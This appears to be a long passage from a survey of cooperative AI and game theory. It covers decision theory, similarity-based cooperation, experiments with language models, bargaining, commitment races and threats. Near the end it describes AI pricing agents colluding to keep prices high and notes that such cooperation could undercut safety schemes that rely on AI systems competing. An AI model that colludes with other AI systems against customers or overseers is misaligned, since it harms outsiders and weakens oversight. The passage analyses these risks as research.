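The method quickly found the best outcome in three games in which both agents always received the same payoff. In one of these games, the best pair of actions gave each agent 11, but the payoff could fall to −30 if only one agent switched actions. In a harder task, where two agents had to move around a grid and collect food together, scores varied widely and fell in the later stages. All four tasks gave the agents a common goal, so they don't test cooperation between agents that want different things. Lin and colleagues justify the open exchange of policies partly by noting that fully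 cooperative agents have no reason to deceive each other.

To support cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the method would also need the finished programs to read each other when they meet, as the simulator and the strict prover do. At present the language model reads the other agent's code, but the program it writes does not, which means the program's action is fixed. Defecting is the best reply to any fixed action, so two agents that take turns replying this way both end up defecting.

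## Cooperation between agents that think alike

Most of the agents described so far cooperate because one agent's policy responds to the other's. Agents' choices can also match when neither responds to the other. Two unconnected calculators given the same sum show the same answer. Similarly, two agents that reason alike tend to reach the same decision about the same problem, and an agent that knows this may have a reason to cooperate.

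### Twins

Suppose a developer makes two exact copies of an agent, separates them and has them play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Each copy wants as many points as possible and doesn't care about the other's score. The copies therefore reason in the same way but do not share values. If neither chooses at random, they make the same choice, so one can't get 3 while the other gets 0. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

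The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against a copy of itself, shows how correlation differs from responsiveness. An agent's choice is evidence of what its twin will do, but it has no effect on the twin. If a developer rewrites one agent so that it defects, a twin that can't see the change still does whatever its own reasoning leads it to do, whereas a responsive counterpart that reads the new code defects too.

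The correlation need not be perfect. Suppose that two agents make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is. An agent that cooperates can expect 2m, and one that defects can expect

3(1 − m) + m = 3 − 2m.

Cooperators therefore do better on average if m is above 3/4. When m is exactly 3/4, the other agent is 75% likely to cooperate if the first cooperates and 25% likely if it defects. A responsive agent needs the same gap of 50 percentage points to make cooperation the better choice. But philosophers disagree about whether an agent should choose by comparing these averages when its choice doesn't affect the other agent's.

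### Two theories of rational choice

In their work on embedded agents, Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that follows evidential decision theory as picking the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Twins that follow this theory cooperate, because an agent that learns it has cooperated also learns that its twin has. An agent that follows causal decision theory compares only what its actions would cause, so twins that follow that theory defect.

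The best argument for defecting is dominance. An agent's choice can't affect what its twin does, so defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the twin does. An agent that cooperates because this would be evidence that its twin cooperates too is mistaking evidence for a cause. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of test questions for language models, in which a gene causes both heart attacks and late waking. Waking late is then evidence of a higher risk of heart attack, but setting an alarm would not reduce that risk.

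The best argument for cooperating is that the dominance argument compares outcomes that can't occur. Twins both get 2 if they cooperate and both get 1 if they don't. An evidential theorist can also reply that the gene is a poor comparison. Someone who sets an alarm because of this argument no longer wakes early for the usual reasons, so their early waking is little evidence about their genes. But twins who both work through the argument still reach the same conclusion.

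Causal theorists answer that the defector gets only 1 because its twin also defects, and that it would have got 0 by cooperating alone. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box and leave behind a smaller sum that is in plain view. The player's choice can't change what is in the box, but players who leave the smaller sum usually find the million.

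This dispute is unresolved, and it affects whether similar agents cooperate. Two identical agents that follow causal decision theory make the same choice, but they both defect and get 1 each. For similarity to lead to cooperation in this way, each agent must also treat the match as a reason to cooperate.

A developer can avoid the dispute. If the developer expects its agents to meet copies of themselves, it does better to build agents that cooperate with copies. A causal theorist can accept this, because the developer's choice of design causes all the copies to act as they do.

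### A signal of how different two policies are

Two developers who work separately don't control each other's designs. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game for this case. Each player submits a policy. Before acting, each policy receives only one piece of information about its opponent, a noisy measure of how different the two policies are, given as a single number.

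A threshold policy cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise. In the simplest version, the players choose only their thresholds, and the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise. The noise is drawn separately for each policy and is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If one player chooses 1/2 and the other 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first policy cooperates 25% of the time and the second 50%.

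Suppose that both players submit a threshold of 1. The gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. Now let one player lower its threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2:

1. The gap rises from 0 to x, so each policy sees x plus noise.
2. The player's own policy cooperates if this number is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x. It defects 2x more often than before and gains 1 each time, for a total of 2x.
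3. The other policy cooperates if the number is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x. The player loses the other's cooperation x of the time. That cooperation is worth 2, so the loss is also 2x.

The player gains nothing by lowering its threshold. If the other's cooperation were worth 3, the player would lose 3x to gain 2x. Raising it doesn't help either, because that also widens the gap. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium.

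Players cooperate here because their policies respond to each other. If a player submits a less cooperative policy, the other policy receives a different number and responds differently to that player. Players who follow causal decision theory can therefore sustain this equilibrium.

The noise can limit how much the policies cooperate. With normally distributed noise and the payoffs used here, policies of this kind cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium, for an average payoff of 1.5. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since a policy with a low enough threshold defects even against its own copy.

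Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable signal of how different they are, players can reach the same cooperative outcomes as with full transparency. Even a signal with only two possible values can be enough. Many of these outcomes are unequal, like the program equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. But in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the signal meets some natural conditions, such as showing the least difference between exact copies, both players get equal payoffs in every equilibrium except those that are worse for both than some other equilibrium. This is because a player that got less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Such a signal therefore determines how the players share the gains from cooperation, which full transparency leaves open.

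### Teaching agents to use the signal

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn such policies. They made the Prisoner's Dilemma harder by turning each action into a complicated mathematical function that the network had to approximate. A network could cooperate partially by getting closer to the cooperative function. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection.

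The researchers started with two random networks and trained them in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. All 26 runs ended in defection. A network gains by cooperating with similar policies only if its opponent already does so, and a random network doesn't.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and against a randomly generated network. This taught the networks to cooperate when the signal showed little difference and to move towards defection as the difference grew. When the two networks in each run then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little closer to mutual cooperation than to mutual defection.

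The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then partly unlearned this cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that practice against random opponents does not prepare a network for opponents trained to be uncooperative. Both networks in each pair also had the same kind of training, so the result doesn't show that agents from developers with different methods would use the signal in the same way.

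### An equilibrium for agents that deviate together

Kundu and colleagues take the agent's point of view instead of the developer's. They define an equilibrium for two agents that each treat a change in their own strategy as evidence that the other will make the same change. Both players start with the same strategy. A player considering a different one assumes that the other will also switch to it with probability b, and will otherwise keep the original. The players are in a similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain by switching.

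If b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. If b is 1, the players are like twins, and only the best strategy that both can follow is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that leaves mutual cooperation gets 1 if the other defects with it and 3 if not:

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

Let b be the probability that if one player switches its action, the other does too. A player that leaves mutual cooperation gets 1 if the other also switches and 3 if not, or 3 − 2b on average. This is no better than the 2 it gets by staying if b is at least 1/2, so mutual cooperation is then stable. A player that leaves mutual defection gets 2 if the other also switches and 0 if not, or 2b on average. This is more than the 1 it gets by staying if b is above 1/2, so mutual defection is then unstable. When b is above 1/2, mutual cooperation is the only similarity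 equilibrium. Program equilibrium never rules out mutual defection in this way.

The threshold depends on how much an agent gains from the other's cooperation relative to what it loses by cooperating. If it gains 5 and loses 1, b needs to be only 1/5. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number does not change the threshold. In some games, no similarity equilibrium exists for certain values of b. For example, a four-price version of the Traveler's Dilemma has none when b is between 0.4 and 0.5.

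The probability b differs from the probability m that two agents make the same choice. An agent told that its counterpart is "60% similar" could interpret the score either way. If it means that the counterpart cooperates 60% of the time when the agent cooperates and always defects when the agent defects, cooperating yields 1.2 on average and defecting yields 1. If it means that their choices match 60% of the time, cooperating still yields 1.2, but defecting yields 1.8. Two agents that both reason evidentially could therefore make different choices after seeing the same score, because they interpret it differently.

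Kundu and colleagues offer the equilibrium as a description of how language models decide. They leave open whether a rational agent should decide this way, and a causal decision theorist would defect even if b were 1.

### Nine models and a similarity score

To see how models use such information, Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own. They raised this figure from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and asked each model ten times at each step.

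| Model | Cooperation as the reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from none to full, and becomes full somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls back to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any level |
| GPT-4o, the oldest model | Mixes both actions throughout and rises slowly |

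When the instructions did not mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as Tewolde and colleagues had also found.

The six models cooperated out of self-interest, not concern for the other agent. Another language model classified the reasons they gave in writing. Maximising one's own payoff was prominent throughout, while concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. As the reported similarity rose, the models' reasoning relied increasingly on the idea that similar players will reach the same decision.

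The models' reasoning also repeats the philosophical dispute. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku sometimes treated the similarity score as the chance that the two players would make the same choice. It calculated an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperated. In other replies, it argued that two rational players would both see that defection dominates. At 100% similarity, GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that both players think the same way and would therefore both defect.

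Some changes to the setup had the effects the similarity equilibrium predicts. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 changed little. When the researchers raised the value of the other agent's cooperation, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation around the predicted 50%.

Other results don't fit the theory. When the researchers told the models how different the agents were, instead of how similar, Claude stopped cooperating and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. In a three-player game with the same threshold of 1/2, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates. Most of the models were small or inexpensive. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which linked greater capability to more favourable attitudes towards evidential decision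 theory, so stronger models may respond more to similarity.

### Scores with no sound basis

A similarity score is useful only if it is evidence of what the other agent will do in the game. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a particular set of questions, and varied the set. Some sets were clearly relevant, such as questions about decision theory. Two were useless by design, because an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent and the score measured how often the results matched.

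The source of the score had little effect on how much the models cooperated. Gemini and Claude cooperated on the basis of matching coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that these scores were noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected as usual. In the earlier experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had cooperated when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable.

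An agent that cooperates for such reasons is easy to exploit, because anyone who can show it a high score can defect and get a payoff of 3.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models, using 150 questions from each of four sets. They compared the models' answers directly, and also had each model read another's answers and explanations and rate how similar the two models were. The models gave high ratings even where their answers rarely agreed, as on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged.

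The models then played each other with these scores. Their average payoffs were:

| Questions behind the score | Score from direct comparison | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.02 | 1.62 |

Mutual defection would give each model 1 and mutual cooperation 2, so the models gained a good deal from most of the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gained because they overestimated how similar they were. The averages also include games against GPT 5.4 mini, which ignored the score in every earlier test of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that cooperates with it gets 0, even if the two answer moral questions very similarly.

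The main weakness of a score based on general questions is that a developer could train an agent to answer moral questions like everyone else's and still defect. The agent's deviation would be undetectable, and Duclaux and colleagues' theorem rules out cooperation between developers who can all do this. The signal in Oesterheld and colleagues' game avoids this problem because it measures how the two policies would act in that very game, so a player can't defect more without affecting it.

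### Strangers that reason alike

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) also found that telling language models they were playing against themselves changed how much they contributed in a repeated public goods game. The models might favour their own kind, or they might expect a copy of themselves to choose as they do.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) studied seven models over more than 200,000 decisions to test whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because they are copies or because their choices correlate. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other's choices correlated with their own. Cooperation depended on whether the model expected the other to reach the same conclusion. If this holds generally, agents from different developers could cooperate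 because they reason similarly, without regarding each other as kin. But the experimenters told the models about the correlation, and real agents would have to discover it for themselves.

In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that infer from conduct how similar they are to each other. Some agents saw the full record of their past games with each other, while others saw how each had played against the same scripted opponents. Agents that planned ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation. The researchers explain this with their theory of embedded Bayesian agents, which treat their own deliberation as evidence about a similar partner.

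A record of conduct is better evidence than an unexplained score. But if the record covers games between the same two agents, each may cooperate because the other has rewarded cooperation before, whether or not they think alike. Such reciprocity is less likely when the records show play against the same third parties, since neither agent has yet had a chance to reward the other.

### How alike agents from different developers are

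In earlier work, Meulemans and colleagues say that agents may be alike because they have a common origin, such as the same base model, or because they arrived separately at similar solutions to similar problems. Either reason can apply to agents from different developers, since companies often build on the same model and different models learn from overlapping data. Kundu and colleagues cite studies that found marked similarities between models from different laboratories in their creativity, their errors and the attacks that work on them.

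*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of models agree in coordination games, where both players gain by matching. The models may agree because they are trying to. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would match in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does best by defecting while the other cooperates.

The evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma is mixed. As the reported similarity rose, six models from five developers switched from defection to cooperation in much the same way, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Za and colleagues found that identical instructions to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions. Even two agents built on the same model are not exact copies of each other if their operators give them different instructions.

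Agents that behave alike when little is at stake may also behave differently when the stakes are higher. *More at Stake* (2026) tested five models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that cooperation depended on both the size of the payoffs and the language of the instructions. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more if told to act selfishly than if told to act cooperatively. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini did the opposite. However, multiplying the payoffs by 10 had little effect in Kundu and colleagues' single games.

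In real deals, higher stakes often also increase the loss for an agent that cooperates alone. If that agent got −8 instead of 0, switching from mutual defection to cooperation would yield 2b − 8(1 − b) = 10b − 8, which is more than 1 only if b is above 0.9. Mutual cooperation would still be stable when b is at least 1/2, but agents that started out expecting defection would need to be almost certain that they think alike.

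## Terms, threats and outsiders

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate and includes no one but the two agents. In many real deals, the agents also have to settle who gets how much, one of them may use threats, and their agreement may harm other people. Visible, stable and responsive rules don't prevent these problems and can make them worse.

### Two fair splits

Suppose two delivery companies, A and B, would save €12 by combining their routes for a day. A supplies twice as many vans as B. A's agent follows the rule that partners share savings in proportion to their contributions, which gives A €8 and B €4. B's agent follows the rule that partners share equally, which gives each company €6. Each agent has committed in advance to refusing any other terms.

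| | B accepts proportional shares | B accepts equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts proportional shares | 8, 4 | 0, 0 |
| A accepts equal shares | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

When each agent insists on its own rule, both get nothing. Each rule is visible and stable, and each agent would cooperate with any other that accepted its terms. But the rules are incompatible, like the two norms in Glass's game that led conditional cooperators to take from each other. Program equilibrium doesn't determine the terms either, because it allows both splits.

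Both developers may have had good reason to insist. Suppose A's developer thinks B's agent will accept proportional shares with probability p. Insisting on them yields 8p on average and adopting equal shares yields 6(1 − p), so insisting is better if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. For B's developer, the threshold is 40%. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to give way, both insist.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) traces such failures to different standards for ranking outcomes. In its smallest example, the players can get either 4 and 1 or 2 each, and both get 0 if they fail to coordinate. The first outcome has the higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin between them gives 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of the two payoffs. Economists have proposed all three standards.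 Some demands fail every reasonable standard, though. For example, if the players can get either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, no standard that treats the players alike favours the second outcome.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play each other. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents typically cooperated. In bargaining games, agents that had learned the same standard did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those that had learned different standards did much worse.

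In one of these games, two players collected coins on a grid. They got the highest total by always collecting certain coins together, but this favoured one player. Under a standard that penalises inequality, the other player can sometimes take a coin alone. In the table, a pair's score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result by one of these two standards.

| First agent's standard | Second agent wants the highest total | Second agent wants less inequality | Second agent accepts either |
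|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Different standards did harm in only one of the two pairings, probably because the game favours one player. If the favoured player wants the highest total, it treats the other player's taking extra coins as defection and punishes the other player for it. If the standards are swapped, the favoured player would tolerate this, but the other player doesn't take extra coins, so neither has anything to punish.

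The agents that accept either standard switch at random when they notice their partner following the other one. This flexibility raised the lowest score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. But a partner that accepts only its favourite standard can exploit a flexible agent. Suppose each delivery company can build either a flexible or a stubborn agent, and two flexible agents settle on each split half the time.

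| | B's agent is flexible | B's agent is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| A's agent is flexible | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |
| A's agent is stubborn | 8, 4 | 0, 0 |

Each company gains 1 by building a stubborn agent if the other company's agent is flexible, but both get nothing if both agents are stubborn. The choice between flexibility and stubbornness is therefore a game of Chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers steer towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

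### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Two agents in a game of Chicken may fail to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without an agreement. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that leave nobody worse off however the game would otherwise have gone. In their example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so by default both send one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war.

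The countries can do better by telling both representatives not to send an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should demand the desert exactly when they would have demanded it with an army.

| What the representatives choose | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs under the new instruction |
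|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Only the result of a clash changes, and it improves for both countries. They don't have to estimate how likely a clash was or agree on who should get the desert. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

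The argument works only if the representatives treat the two games alike, which is hard to guarantee. Representatives that cared about their countries' real payoffs would see that a clash is now harmless and would always make a demand, so both countries would always get 1. A country that had expected to get 2 by default would then be worse off for having agreed, and the improvement would no longer be safe.

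Safe improvements are easier to find if the players can make payments. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes one that uses an outside investor. Suppose that two players in Chicken each get −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. They first write their choices on paper. If both write "dare", they commit to swerve instead and each pay 12 to whoever holds a certain security. Each still ends up with −9, so their incentives are the same as before. But they can sell the security beforehand and split the proceeds. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random, the security pays 24 once in 36 games on average, so it is worth 2/3. Selling it at that price raises the players' combined expected payoff from 5⅓ to 6, the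 most the game allows.

In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments make safe improvements much more common. Payments also tend to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because they give the players more ways to divide the gains.

### Programs that renegotiate

If the players disagree about which improvement to use, they face their original bargaining problem again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for programs that read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each of them 1. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may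 insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

A renegotiating program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too.
2. It works out what the two programs would do by default.
3. If both programs specify the same improvement on that result, it does its part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise it acts as it would have by default.

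With such programs, the assistants could insist on different slots by default and still meet in slot 3. Each program can instead list every outcome it would accept, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap, so the programs don't have to choose the same improvement in advance. A program's list can depend on the other program.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain beliefs, each player loses nothing by using a program of this kind that accepts a particular fallback. The fallback gives each player the least it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can gain without another losing. In the delivery example, company A gets €6 and company B gets €4, as much as each would get by giving in completely, and €2 of the possible saving is lost. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will agree on anything better.

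The programs must be able to read each other exactly, and the players must submit them independently. Each player must also be certain that offering a fallback will not make the other bargain harder. Without a fallback, delivery company A might accept equal shares for fear of getting nothing. With one, A gets at least €6 even if it insists on €8, so it has no reason to give way. B then gets €4 instead of €6. If B reasons the same way, both always insist, and together they save €10 instead of €12.

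A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, accepts that the published program offers its fallback too freely and needs revision. It proposes offering the fallback only to a counterpart whose demands are no higher than they would have been without the fallback. An agent would then have to verify what its counterpart would have demanded otherwise, which is much harder than observing the actual demand.

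### When prediction does harm

An agent that always makes the best of what it observes is easy to predict, which gives an advantage to whoever commits first. If B's agent works this way, A's agent can commit to "€8 for us or no deal". B's agent then accepts €4, because refusing would yield nothing.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this effect in games where one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. Simulation helps when lack of trust is the only obstacle. In one example, Alice considers letting a company's AI invest her $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000, but the company could instruct it to steal her money instead. Without simulation, she refuses. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7% of the time and Alice simulates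 five times out of six. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

In another game, the ability to simulate hurts the player who has it.

| | Simulated player goes left | Simulated player goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator goes up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator goes down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, going left is better for the simulated player whatever the simulator does, so the simulator goes down and gets 2. If the simulated player knows that the simulator will predict its move and choose the best reply, going left still gives it 1, but going right makes the simulator go up, which gives the simulated player 2. The simulator then gets only 1, less than it would get without the ability to predict.

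Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two partners can each earn 100 from a joint project, and the first partner then protects the money with a random four-letter password. The second partner could steal the money by guessing the password, but doesn't try because a wrong guess means prison. If the second partner can cheaply simulate the first partner's choice of password, theft becomes safe. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the project, so neither earns the 100.

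The benefit of simulating another agent depends on what the simulator learns. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that sees only the probabilities with which the other player will act. This protects privacy, because simulating an agent that picks a password at random reveals only that every password is equally likely. But it also removes the benefit of simulation in simple trust games. In the paper's example, Alice gains 20 if she trusts a robot that cooperates and loses 100 if it defects, so she trusts it if it cooperates more than 100/120 (about 83%) of the time. The robot's owner can set the rate just above this level. Alice then gains too little to cover the cost of simulation, so she does not simulate, and the owner has no reason to choose a cooperative robot. An agent should therefore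 reveal whether it will cooperate, but not secrets that a partner could use against it.

### Threats and commitment races

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, hoping to make the other his slave. To stay free, the other makes himself ignore all threats. This should work, because the threatener can see that threats are useless. But in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit argues that it would be irrational for the other man to ignore this threat, especially if a rescue party has just landed and he would soon be free if he gave up the coconut.

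Whether adopting the disposition was a good idea is a separate question. Let ε be the chance of such a lapse. If slavery is a loss of 10 and death a loss of 1,000, ignoring threats is the better policy when 1,000ε is less than 10, which means ε is below 1%. An exception for threats that the threatener will certainly carry out would save the victim's life in a lapse. But the threatener could see the exception and commit to carrying out every threat, so the victim would lose the disposition's protection.

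Two agents that can both make commitments may each try to commit before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences. It compares their situation to the centipede game, in which players could gain together by waiting, but each has a reason to stop early. All the agents would gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains individually by committing sooner, when it knows less.

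The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how such a race could end badly. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before either learns what the other has done. In the delivery companies' choice between flexible and stubborn agents, committing raises A's payoff from 7 to 8 if B has not committed, but lowers it from 6 to 0 if B has. A therefore expects to gain from committing if it thinks the chance that B has already committed is below 1/7. For B, the limit is 1/5.

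In such races, transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, but it also lets agents verify cooperative ones, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out.

One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. During the delay, agents can see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. However, each agent may wait for the other to withdraw first.

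Another approach is to make failed threats less harmful. An agent can give its successor a surrogate goal, a new goal that the successor values slightly more than the original one. For example, a company's agent might care slightly more about a worthless file than about its customer records. A threatener then does better to threaten the file, and if the threat fails, the company loses only the file. The threatener has no reason to object, because the successor gives in as readily as before. But the threatener must be able to verify that the successor really has the new goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

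An agent can also adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. Suppose an attacker demands 3 for not destroying data worth 10 to the victim, and would lose 1 by destroying it. If the victim would pay, the threat earns the attacker 3. If the attacker can see that the victim never pays, it does better not to make the threat, since making it and carrying it out yields −1. The policy deters only attackers that respond to it, and an attacker that committed to its threat before learning the victim's policy will destroy the data anyway.

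Such a policy also has to distinguish threats from hard bargains. A natural test is whether refusing leaves the agent worse off than if the other party had stayed away. By this test, "€8 for us or no deal" is a hard bargain, while "€8 for us or we block your depot" is a threat. But agents may disagree about what each party is entitled to without a deal. Suppose a cloud provider says it will end a customer's contract unless the customer pays double. This is a hard bargain if the provider was free to leave, but looks more like a threat if it had encouraged the customer to depend on it.

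Kokotajlo's agents cannot apply this test, because by his definition they don't care whether someone's past malice led to their present options. Agents that do care may apply it wrongly. In Stastny and colleagues' coin game, some agents punished partners that were only following a different standard of fairness. If two agents both refuse threats but disagree about what each would have without a deal, each may treat the other's ordinary offer as a threat, and neither will back down.

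### Cooperation at others' expense

When the two suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, they weaken the prosecutor's case. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that cooperation between AI agents can be undesirable for similar reasons. Firms increasingly let algorithms set their prices, and customers benefit if those algorithms compete. Some proposals for AI safety also rely on competition between AI systems.

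For example, suppose two shops sell the same product and can earn €4 or €3 on each sale. If both choose €3, 100 customers buy and the shops share them equally. If both choose €4, ten customers stop buying. If only one shop chooses €3, all 100 customers go there.

| | Second shop earns €4 a sale | Second shop earns €3 a sale |
|---|---|---|
| First shop earns €4 a sale | 180, 180 | 0, 300 |
| First shop earns €3 a sale | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

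This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means keeping prices high. Two strict provers that treated the high price as cooperation would both charge it, without any contract or exchange of promises. A published guarantee to match any lower price could have the same effect, although it looks like a benefit to customers. It removes the reason to undercut, because a shop that cut its price would then earn 150 instead of 300, which is less than the 180 it gets by keeping the price high.

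The two shops together gain €60 by keeping prices high. The 90 remaining customers pay €90 more in total, and the other ten go without something they would have bought, so customers lose more than the shops gain. When the delivery companies combine their routes, they can save fuel and drivers' time without charging anyone more. The four conditions for cooperation hold equally in both cases. The cases differ in whether the gains come from outsiders, and the two agents' payoffs don't show this difference.

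High or matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because two competing shops with the same costs may charge the same price. An inspector who knows the shops' costs and customers could check whether each shop is charging its most profitable price given the other's current price. This is true of both shops when they charge the low price, but when they both charge the high price, either could raise its immediate profit from 180 to 300 by undercutting the other. If neither does, each may be holding back because it expects the other to respond to a cut.

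Regulators could also limit what pricing agents learn about each other, since Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed when transparency fell below a threshold. The limits could be partial, so that the delivery companies' agents could still show each other how they would share routes while keeping their pricing rules private. But these limits would not stop agents that keep prices high because they reason alike.

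## Evidence from language-model agents

The agents of the shops and delivery companies follow written rules. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from training, and even its developer has no complete description of what it will do. It takes experiments to find out whether such agents can be predicted, keep to a rule, read each other's rules and cooperate with strangers.

### Forecasting a model's choices

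Za and colleagues tested whether models cooperate with strangers whose choices correlate with their own. They also tried to forecast what a model would do in situations they had not yet shown it, using only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios per model. Across seven models, the forecasts explained 51% of the variance in behaviour on average, and 70% at best.

Forecasts of this quality are useful but rough. Suppose a model's cooperation rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A forecast that explains 51% of the variance leaves errors with a standard deviation of

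30 × √(1 − 0.51) ≈ 21 points.

A model's counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma needs to forecast the chance p that the model cooperates with a cooperator and the chance q that it cooperates with a defector. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if p − q is above 50 percentage points. If the forecasts are 90% and 10%, the forecast difference is 80 points. If the errors in the two forecasts are independent, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the true difference is below 50 points about 16% of the time. If the forecast difference is only 60 points, the true difference is below 50 points about 37% of the time. A counterpart that cares only about its average payoff should still cooperate in both cases, but it will sometimes cooperate with a model whose true difference is too small.

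The 51% figure also doesn't measure how well the method forecasts the difference between p and q, because a model can be easy to forecast without being responsive.

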